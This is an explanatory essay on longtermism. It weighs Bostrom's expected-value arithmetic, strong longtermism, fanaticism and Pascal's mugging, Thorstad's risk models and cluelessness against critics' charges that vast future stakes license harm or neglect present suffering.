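# Do appeals to the far future or the whole universe distort moral judgement about present decisions?

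## What is the argument from the size of the future, and what is it accused of?

Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of the main moral priorities of people alive today. The publisher's description of the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025) contrasts longtermism with familiar calls for foresight about climate change or poverty, which look ahead a few decades or perhaps a century. Longtermists look ahead thousands or millions of years. Philosophers at Oxford developed most of the view over the past two decades, and it spread through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good.

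The best-known argument for longtermism is that far more people may live after the present generation than live now, if humanity does not destroy itself. An act that makes survival very slightly more likely could therefore do more good than one that helps a great many people today. Critics reply that, on this reasoning, a large enough future outweighs anything in the present, including killing and lying, and that thinking in such quantities leads people to judge badly. They are similarly suspicious of arguments that count value across the whole universe, not only in humanity's future.

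### The pieces of the argument

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a one in ten chance of saving fifty people, and otherwise no effect, saves five people in expectation, although the actual result will be either fifty or none. Expected value lets us compare a certain, modest benefit with an unlikely, large one. Under this measure, even the smallest probabilities count, and philosophers dispute whether they should.

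The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) defines it as a risk that intelligent life that began on Earth will go extinct prematurely, or will permanently and drastically lose its potential for a desirable future. Humanity would therefore suffer an existential catastrophe if it survived but stagnated forever, or if it mastered every technology but used it to build a dismal future that no one could undo. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 percent, though he concedes that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

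Judging how bad such a catastrophe would be requires a view about the value of lives that have not started. Bostrom sets aside the deeper disputes and assumes for simplicity that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. This is close to the total view, according to which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist.

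Bostrom uses a thought experiment from Derek Parfit to show what difference the assumption makes. In 1984, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war than between the two wars. Parfit disagreed, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history, which may otherwise continue for another billion years. Someone with a person-affecting view would reject this reasoning. On that view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for particular people, and people who never exist because of extinction lose nothing. The deaths of the last one percent are still terrible, but the loss of the billion years that might have followed doesn't make the outcome any worse.

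### Bostrom's multiplication

The argument builds on Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that with very advanced technology, the reachable part of the universe could sustain an enormous population living happy lives, so every year of delay in getting there means that some people who could have lived never will. He still advised utilitarians to put safety before speed, because a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future that a catastrophe would eliminate entirely.

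The later paper contains the arithmetic that critics and defenders both quote. It begins with a modest case in which Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of roughly a hundred years each.

Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million. The expected gain is

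10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

which is a hundred million. In all but one of a hundred million cases the project changes nothing, and yet by this measure it beats a project that is certain to save ten million people.

Bostrom thinks the Earth-only figure is far too low because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. The table lists his three estimates and applies the same small reduction in risk to each, assuming the estimate is correct.

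| What the future holds | Bostrom's lower bound | Expected lives from a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives | 10⁸ |
| Biological humans across the accessible universe | 10³⁴ life-years, or about 10³² lives | 10²⁴ |
| Minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ life-years, or about 10⁵² lives | 10⁴⁴ |

The arithmetic in his most dramatic sentence is wrong as printed. He gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives a one percent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰, and imagines a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives, but he writes a hundred billion times a billion, which is 10²⁰. The error understates his case by a factor of ten billion, so it doesn't weaken the argument, though it may be a sign that people have poor intuitions about numbers this large and this small.

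Bostrom writes that "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk has more expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. For anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, he proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He immediately adds that the rule is not absolute, because there are other moral ends, and that it is useful for setting priorities.

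Concern about extinction does not depend on these sums. Bostrom lists other grounds for it, including a duty to look after what earlier generations handed down and the philosopher Robert Adams's proposal that humanity's future is a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. But these grounds do not give preventing extinction the overwhelming priority that alarms the critics.

### Strong longtermism, in two versions

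Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, both then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, turned this line of thought into a general thesis. The first version, a working paper titled *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, came out in September 2019 as "work in progress". Greaves and MacAskill (2021) rewrote it under the same title, but the two versions differ more than the title suggests.

Strong longtermism is the view that far-future effects are the most important determinant either of how good our options are (the axiological form) or of what we ought to do (the deontic form). The 2021 paper defines the axiological form as the claim that, in the most important decision situations people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant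 date, say a hundred years from now. "Best" means best given the information available at the time of the decision.

The claim about duty has the same shape, with "one ought to choose" in place of "is near-best overall". Greaves and MacAskill say plainly that it does not follow from the claim about value unless one assumes consequentialism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best outcome. They offer a separate argument for it, and that argument covers only cases where no serious side constraint stands in the way. (A side constraint is a moral rule, such as the rule against killing the innocent, that limits how anyone may pursue good outcomes.)

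For the claim about value, their benchmark from global health is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate that spending a billion dollars on well-chosen AI safety work would lower existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. At that rate, $100 of the work is worth as much as saving a trillion lives on their main estimate of 10²⁴ expected future beings, a million lives on their low estimate of 10¹⁸, and a hundred on their most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures.

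The 2019 version of the paper says that, when evaluating actions, we can often "simply ignore all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years", at least in the first instance, and that short-run effects do little more than break ties. Critics hold the claim about ignoring effects against the authors, but the 2021 version drops it. The closest passage in the later version says that, where the thesis holds, one can find the near-best options by "focussing in the first instance only on far-future effects". The authors add that their claims are only comparative, and that they do not think near-term benefits are small in any absolute sense. The thesis also covers less than it did in 2019, when it was said to hold in "a wide class of decision situations". The 2021 version argues for it when a society or donor has money to spend on any cause, and when a person is choosing a career.

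So anyone who quotes the "ignore" sentence as the current position is quoting a draft that has since been replaced. The 2021 text is narrower in scope, but the procedure has changed less than the wording, because a reader who follows it still sorts the options by their far-future effects before looking at anything else.

The later paper also contains a restriction with some bearing on whether the theory permits atrocities. Its central premise compares near-term benefits with the far-future benefits available "without net near-future harm", and part of the proof works only after removing every option that does such harm. Suppose one plan brings 100 units of far-future benefit but does 95 units of near-term harm, and another brings 10 units and does no harm. The harmless plan is better overall, by 10 to 5, although it is far worse for the distant future, so the thesis would fail. The paper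 calls the removal innocuous for its argument, which is right because the argument only needs to show that good and harmless options exist. But the removal does not protect people alive today. On the main estimate, a cut in risk of one in a hundred million is worth 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the present population. If a harmful option offered that much extra safety, it would be the better option on this calculation alone.

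### Three complaints

Hostile essays on longtermism usually run several charges together. They are worth pulling apart, because a fact that settles one may leave another untouched.

The licence objection is that astronomical-stakes reasoning permits or requires acts that are normally forbidden. Émile Torres, a former visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this objection in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs in July 2021. Torres argues that longtermism "contains all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", and that people who believe the stakes are so high may be willing to use "extraordinary means" against anyone in their way. As evidence, Torres quotes Bostrom's last calculation, including its incorrect product, and infers that the right thing to do in such a case is "obviously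 to sacrifice billions of living human beings".

Bostrom only compared two benefits, ranking a cut in risk above the rescue of a billion people. Passing over a rescue to do something more valuable is morally different from killing people, at least for anyone who believes in side constraints. For a strict consequentialist the difference does not matter in itself, so Torres's inference holds. Torres is therefore right about one moral theory that a longtermist might hold, but the essay does not show that longtermists must hold it.

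The philosopher Alice Crary makes the same charge in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (spring 2023). She writes that on the longtermist picture, avoiding extinction would justify "almost any means", including steps that lead to the suffering and death of millions in the near term. She grants that not all longtermists contemplate violence and that some actively oppose it. Her complaint about those opponents, which is fairer and harder to dismiss than an accusation of genocidal intent, is that they offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against where their calculations could lead.

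The distortion objection is that reasoning on this scale worsens people's judgement in practice, whatever the theory itself permits. Crary writes of the "warping moral effects" of a fascination with extinction, which in her view leads intelligent people to ask whether global heating would "only" kill billions. Torres makes a similar point about Bostrom's description of the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples" in the larger picture, and fears that such language gives people a moral excuse for minimising the next atrocity. Torres also reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint work under pressure from longtermists after Torres published a critique. If true, that is an ugly way for a well-funded community to treat a critic, but it is weak evidence that reasoning on this scale distorts judgement, since communities with no interest in the far future have done the same.

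In the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach accept that philosophers like MacAskill have good intentions, but worry that others can bend a legitimate concern to serve "messianic convictions", political agendas and corporate interests. They ask the reader to imagine a billionaire whose technology does harm now and might do much worse later. The billionaire could promote thinkers who dwell on the distant danger, so that the public worries less about the present harm and regulators do not threaten the profits. Kaspersen and Wallach note that institutes studying the existential risks of AI draw much of their funding from billionaires who are building it. These donors therefore have a motive to use the strategy, and Kaspersen and Wallach treat it as already visible in debates about AI, though they cite no case in which a donor set out to use it.

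The third complaint is that longtermists neglect present suffering. This is the one they can deny least easily, because they set out to rank priorities. Peter Singer, whose work on poverty inspired effective altruism, objected early. Bostrom had warned against frittering away scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Singer, as quoted in Current Affairs, called this "harsh language" for donations to the global poor. Bostrom's passage does not mention the poor, but Singer's reading is reasonable, because a few paragraphs earlier Bostrom had concluded that even rescuing a billion people was the lesser good.

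Torres and Crary both make this complaint about climate change, which leading longtermists rank below engineered pathogens and AI because it seems less likely to cause human extinction. They also cite a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation. Beckstead reasoned that rich countries produce more innovation and have more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. He therefore found it more plausible that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. This is one of the critics' better examples because it shows concern for the far future changing which people alive today take priority, even when no one lies or kills.

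In a passage that Crary quotes, Singer keeps the concern for the future but doubts the special methods for acting on it. He argues that if this is a pivotal moment in history, helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely as anything else to lead to a good future, and if it is not, the help was still worth giving. Greaves and MacAskill allow that bednets might turn out to be best for the far future too, but they think this unlikely and call such a coincidence a "surprising and suspicious convergence". Crary rejects Singer's approach for a different reason. She thinks effective altruism overlooks the injustices that keep people poor, whether or not it focuses on the far future.

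Some versions of the neglect charge attack a stronger thesis than the one in the text they criticise. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes longtermism as the view that one's highest duty is to raise the odds of humanity's survival and its colonisation of a supercluster of galaxies. That is close to the version of strong longtermism that concerns duty, but it adds the goal of colonisation. Plain longtermism treats the far future as one key priority among others, so it still allows spending on malaria.

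### What longtermists have revised

The narrowing between 2019 and 2021 has continued. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney ask how expansive a form of the thesis is plausible. One of their starting points is the concession that the standard argument, which Greaves co-wrote, supports only a "rather minimal" form.

Some longtermists now criticise Maxipok too, arguing that it tacitly assumes that possible futures fall into two clusters, the nearly worthless and the nearly ideal. If so, all that would matter is moving probability from the bad cluster to the good one. They doubt this assumption because different groups may control different shares of the resources of space, and some will use their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere in between. They also think that values and institutions could become permanent within the coming century without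 an existential catastrophe.

Their leading example is a choice about world government. Suppose that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian rule and so reduce the value of all future civilisation by 5 percent. Someone following maxipok would choose the government because it makes humanity safer, even though it lowers the expected value of the future. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it.

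Defenders of maxipok answer that Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, to be judged by how often it guides people well and not by whether a counterexample exists. They add that rival powers can agree not to end the world without agreeing on what it should become. Once longtermists aim to shape which values and institutions last, they need a view about whose values those should be, and they will act on it without most people having been asked. Dropping maxipok removes one route to an authoritarian bargain, but it gives those who raise the licence objection a new reason to worry.

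## Do tiny probabilities of vast value outweigh everything else?

Maxipok and the proposals to replace it all assume that a slight change in probability is worth a great deal when multiplied by the value of an enormous future. Many people who use expected value elsewhere balk at this. They insure their houses, and they would fund a vaccine trial with a one in ten chance of success. But they don't believe that a one in a hundred million chance of anything could be worth more than rescuing ten million people for certain. Either they are making a mistake about probability, or it is wrong to multiply value by probability in such cases.

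### A wallet for happy days

The best-known example is Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named the problem in a blog post two years earlier. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun proposes a deal to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a chance of heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

Pascal counts value in happy days, with no upper limit and no aversion to risk. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes at one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which is 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

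10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days,

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

The mugger only had to name a large enough number, and did nothing to make himself more credible. If Pascal had been a thousand times more sceptical, the mugger could have promised a thousand times more. Every quantity is finite, so Pascal cannot justify rejecting the offer by objecting to infinite values, as critics of his original wager do.

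Pascal gives up a better defence too soon. When the mugger first offers to repay him in money, Pascal answers that larger promises are less believable. He puts the chance of receiving 100 livres at one in a thousand, and the chance of receiving 20,000 much lower. If his confidence always fell at least as fast as the promises grew, the mugger could not persuade him by promising more. He loses because he settles on a single probability that the mugger would keep any promise, however extravagant. He might also have asked whether some other stranger would reward him just as lavishly for keeping his wallet. With no evidence either way, the two possibilities may cancel out.

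These defences work less well against longtermists, whose estimates don't depend on a stranger's word. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a present-day pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday acts might affect it. Doubting magical powers doesn't help against this argument, so we need a general view on how to trade probability against value.

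### Two thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that giving up expected value does not solve the problem. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9 percent, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

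Larger steps reach tiny probabilities of vast value sooner. Suppose each trade makes the prize ten times bigger and its probability 1 percent smaller than it was. After *n* trades, the prize is 10ⁿ times the original and the probability is 0.99ⁿ.

| Trades accepted | Size of the prize | Probability of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 23,000 |
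| 2,291 | 10²²⁹¹ | about 1 in 10 billion |

Each trade offers ten times the prize for a slightly lower chance of winning it, so refusing any one of them seems absurdly cautious. But someone who accepts them all gives up a certain good and will almost certainly get nothing.

Now suppose that every trade really is an improvement. "Better than" is normally transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It follows that the last ticket is better than the first. The devil could have started with any good, however large, and carried on until the probability was as small as he liked. So any certain good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently large good, which is what decision theorists mean by fanaticism. (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.)

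Anyone who rejects that conclusion can hold that at some point a slight loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or they can deny transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before, although the last is not better than the first. The usual worry about denying transitivity is that a trader could charge such a person a small fee for each "improvement" until they were back where they started. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to deny transitivity, but they think the other options are bad enough to justify taking the idea more seriously.

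Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is only a claim about which gamble is better, so a fanatic can still think it wrong to steal a ticket for the better gamble.

### The escapes and what they cost

The most natural reason to refuse a trade is that value has a ceiling. If ten billion years of happy life is nearly as good as life can get, a hundred billion years adds almost nothing and is not worth any risk. People who rank gambles by expected value have no other way to avoid preferring tiny chances of vast value. Without a ceiling, for any good there is another worth more than ten billion times as much, and a one in ten billion chance of the larger good has a higher expected value than the certainty of the smaller one.

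A ceiling on value fits badly with the total view, on which each additional happy life adds as much as the last. It also has odd results even when no probabilities are tiny. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra happy years matter less than the extra second of misery, so the first bet is better. A limit on how bad outcomes can be is even harder to believe, because it would mean that extra years of suffering eventually hardly matter.

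Even with a ceiling on value, long shots can still determine which choice is best. Imagine a utopia whose historians report an equally happy past, though there is a slight chance that an earlier generation faked the records to hide its horrors. If the records are right, the world is already near the ceiling, so a modest benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could then be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records were faked. Ordinary caution, such as preferring to save ten lives for certain over an even chance of saving nine or eleven, doesn't rule out fanaticism either. Caution extreme enough to rule it out brings back the problem in the case of the two coins.

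The other popular way to avoid this conclusion is to ignore small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a letter of 1714. But any outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely, and nobody should ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a revised version that ignores the best and worst extremes of a gamble except to break ties.

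The repaired version gives sensible results for middling probabilities and strange ones near the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a gamble with a probability just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than one with a probability just above it of creating a single life. A chance of 1.1 in 100,000 still beats any certain good if the prize is large enough. Anyone who found the devil's last ticket ridiculous will probably find this gamble ridiculous too.

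People are also bad at judging which probabilities to ignore. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1 in 100 chance of being false as on one with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one. Wilkinson concludes that we should give little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd. That seems right, but poor intuitions about a 1 percent chance are not evidence that a chance of one in ten quadrillion matters.

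The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring small probabilities by arguing that we live only once, so nobody makes enough choices for the longest odds to pay off. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for selfish decisions. He replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and countless people make such choices, so the long shots pay off eventually. But that can take too long. If all eight billion people alive each took one independent gamble at Pascal's odds, the chance that even one would win is less than one in a million. Wilkinson's reply might still hold if the universe contains infinitely many decision-makers, which he considers plausible.

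### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson begins with a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria with certainty or to fund speculative research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He admits that funding the research goes against his own intuition, but he defends that choice without assuming that expected value is the right measure.

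One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose you would rather save a thousand lives for certain than take a one in ten billion chance of any good, however large. If some gamble at those odds is better than saving one life, then a gamble for a thousand times as much should be better than saving a thousand lives, since only the scale has changed, and that contradicts your preference. Suppose instead that no gamble at those odds is better than saving one life, or than the smallest benefit you can think of. Then there must be two probabilities between one in ten billion and certainty, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

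Wilkinson's most ingenious argument relies on our ignorance about the past. Nobody knows exactly how much happiness and suffering there was in the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation in South Asia, and nothing we do now can change it. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding it to both options can make the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Even opponents of expected value accept that this makes the long shot better. Yet an opponent of fanaticism would have to accept this today while knowing that, if they found out what happened in the Indus Valley, they would go back to saying the long shot was no better, whatever they had learned.

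The proof depends on how wide the uncertainty is. If the uncertainty has the distribution in Wilkinson's example, and the choice is between a safe option that saves one life and a long shot with a one-in-ten-billion chance of success, the spread must be about ten billion lives. No one is that unsure about a single Bronze Age civilisation, and Wilkinson allows that knowledge of ancient history could rule out the troublesome cases. Uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets may be wide enough, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued.

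Fanaticism has problems of its own. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, even though every prize is finite. Whatever she wins, giving it back and playing again would have higher expected value. Beckstead and Thomas prove that, given a very weak assumption, every fanatical theory ranks some gamble above every prize that gamble could yield, whether or not the theory uses expected value.

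They also show that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. A civilisation at the limits of technology might be almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It could build a magnificent utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its people were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and would continue as long as any doubt remained.

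Critics of longtermism cannot refute it just by showing that it leads to fanaticism, because their own view of risk will require them to refuse an excellent trade somewhere. According to a forum summary of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill treat fanaticism as one of the strongest objections to their position and cite Wilkinson in reply. But even if that reply succeeds, it shows only that fanaticism is no worse than its rivals, which is a weak basis for telling people to give up goods they are sure to get.

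Someone who thinks fanaticism is probably false may still have to act on it. Suppose you are unsure which moral theory is right, and you handle that doubt as you would any other, by giving each theory a weight and adding up the weighted values they assign to an outcome. If you put 99 percent of the weight on a theory that limits how good an outcome can be and 1 percent on a theory that doesn't, the second can still add any amount to the total, so your choices will be fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas derive this from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, and it holds however little weight the fanatical theory gets. They note that it could equally be an objection to this way of handling moral doubt. One alternative is to follow whichever theory you find most likely, but a person torn between two theories at 51 and 49 percent would then ignore the second completely.

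### How much future is there to save?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions how much value is at stake, which the discussion so far has taken as given. He grants longtermists expected value and the total view, and asks how long humanity would last if the risks were as high as many of them believe.

Let each century that humanity survives be worth *v*, and let the risk of extinction in every century be *r*. The chance of surviving the next two centuries is (1 − *r*)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − *r*)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

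*V* = *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it brings the value of this century, *v*, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, *V*. Together these come to

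*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*,

so the project is worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth does not depend on *r*, the risk per century. When *r* is high, the cut removes more percentage points, but each point gains a shorter future because something else will probably wipe out humanity soon. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century of value.

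If we measure the cut in risk in percentage points, the project is worth less when risk is high. With Bostrom's Earth-only population and a constant risk of 20 percent per century, his cut of one in a hundred million gains 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹/0.2, or 50 lives, compared with his estimate of a hundred million. The gain would match his estimate only if the risk in later centuries were around one in ten million per century.

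Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value does not grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century at once, which no known project could do, is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

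Longtermists usually answer that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described our era as a "time of perils", in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. If humanity gets through this period and later risk is very low, surviving the present century could lead to an immense future. Thorstad adds this to his model as a perilous period of *N* centuries at 20 percent risk, followed by a permanently lower risk. The table shows the value of then cutting this century's risk by 10 percent, in multiples of the present century's value.

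| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument works only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad's text gives 160 for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula gives 16. He compares a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day this weekend to one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to stay alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die during the year whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time.

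Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the danger will pass. The philosopher Toby Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several nations already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting the world would give such a nation at most twenty times as many people to protect, and the argument needs risk to fall by far more than that. Another proposal is that richer societies will spend more on safety, but most longtermists trace the danger to new technology, and safety research can produce dangerous technology too. Thorstad doesn't address the suggestion that advanced AI will end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every risk. This is a large omission, because anyone who expects that outcome has a reason to think the danger will be short-lived.

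*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on an effective altruism forum, instead quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. This answer is stronger than it may look, because an average over possible futures depends mostly on the longest ones. Suppose you give only a 1 percent chance to risk falling to one in ten million per century after two dangerous centuries. In Thorstad's model, a 10 percent cut in today's risk would then be worth about 1,600 centuries, even if the other 99 percent of possibilities were worth nothing.

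A 1 percent chance is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's case, but almost all the value of the project now comes from a hypothesis that the person considers very unlikely. Thorstad's model still leaves astronomical stakes for people who accept this averaging, but it shows where those stakes come from and how much they depend on a guess about risks thousands of years from now. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) identifies three further errors in the usual calculations and argues that correcting them brings the value substantially below leading estimates.

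### Which way do the effects go?

A calculation like this also assumes that we know which acts make extinction less likely, but most consequences of most acts are unpredictable. Helping someone across the road delays a few drivers, which may change when they get home and which children they conceive, and those children will change the lives of others. After a few centuries, the population may consist entirely of people who would not otherwise have existed. If the consequences of an act determine its moral value, we can seem clueless about what to do.

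In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguishes simple sources of this ignorance from complex ones. Helping someone across the road is a simple case. It might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to do so. The actual effects will probably not cancel out, just as a person who takes steps at random will probably not end up back where they started. But our expectations do cancel, and those are what count when we make a decision in advance. *consequentialism and cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this reply for ordinary acts such as saving a child's life.

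In complex cases we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Distributing bednets changes a population's size, income and politics, and each of these changes could help or harm later generations in ways that are neither random nor symmetrical. We can still estimate the value of every effect and add up the estimates, and Greaves concedes that this may be the right response. But the estimates will often be little more than guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the answer.

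Longtermists reply that we should choose acts aimed directly at the far future, such as reducing existential risk. That helps if we know the act reduces the risk. Thorstad reports that leading longtermists oppose developing even asteroid deflection, because they think mining or military users would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

When the stakes are this large, a small mistake about whether a project raises or lowers the risk of extinction can do enormous harm. On Bostrom's Earth-only figure, a project with three chances in a hundred million of preventing extinction and two of causing it would save a hundred million lives in expectation. If those two probabilities were swapped, the project would instead destroy a hundred million lives in expectation. No evidence we could realistically collect would tell us which project we had, so an argument that depends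 on probabilities this small gives us very little reason to accept a definite harm now.

### A small risk, or a small share of a large one

Pascal's mugger is almost certainly lying, however many people give him their wallets. In an election, by contrast, a single vote is very unlikely to be decisive, but the voters together determine who wins. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting, on the ground that one person's tiny effect contributes to something that is not improbable at all.

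Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 10 percent, and 100,000 people working together could reduce it to 9 percent. Each of them would reduce the chance by an average of one in ten million. If each ignored a probability that small, nobody would do the work. But the work would save 80 million of the eight billion people now alive in expectation, or 800 per worker, without counting anyone in the future. Ignoring small probabilities one person at a time is a bad policy here, for the same reason it would be bad for every citizen to stay at home on election day.

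Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that discounting small probabilities does not defeat longtermism, although it does protect people from Pascal's mugger, according to a forum summary of the paper. Her conclusion is easier to accept when the total risk is substantial and there is good evidence that people working together would lower it. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is less reassuring. They put the chance of preventing catastrophe at about one in a trillion for a $100 donation to AI safety, and at only one in 100,000 for $1 billion in spending.

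## Can enormous stakes override rights and duties?

Expected value ranks options from better to worse. Most people believe that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best result, and that nobody has to give up everything for strangers. Someone with these beliefs could accept every figure in the case for longtermism and still deny any duty to act on it. Greaves and MacAskill offer an argument for such a duty that is meant for people who are not consequentialists.

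### From the best option to the one we ought to choose

Greaves and MacAskill hold that one ought to choose an option close to the best if "the axiological stakes are very high" (the options differ enormously in value), "there are no serious side-constraints", and "the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor". A prerogative is a permission to give one's own life and family more weight than an impartial observer would. They claim that the most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions, so people ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. If the near-best options overall are also near-best for the far future, deontic strong longtermism follows.

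To support the conditional, they cite Kant's notorious view that one should not lie even if a friend's life depends on it. Critics often object that Kant ignored how much was at stake. Prerogatives also seem to shrink when the stakes are high. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives.

Greaves and MacAskill base their claim about today's decisions mainly on choosing a career and choosing where to send money already set aside for good causes. Neither choice normally requires violating anyone's rights. How much to give in total is a harder question, because their argument might require giving nearly everything. They answer that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice required, rich societies are far below it.

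The clause about side constraints is their most direct answer to the licence objection, and it narrows a principle in the 2019 draft. In *Staking Our Future*, a reply to that draft, Mogensen describes the principle as the claim that when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives alike "tend to be insignificant in comparison". The licence objection follows almost directly from that wording. The 2021 argument does not apply to a choice that involves killing an innocent person, so nobody can cite it as a reason to kill.

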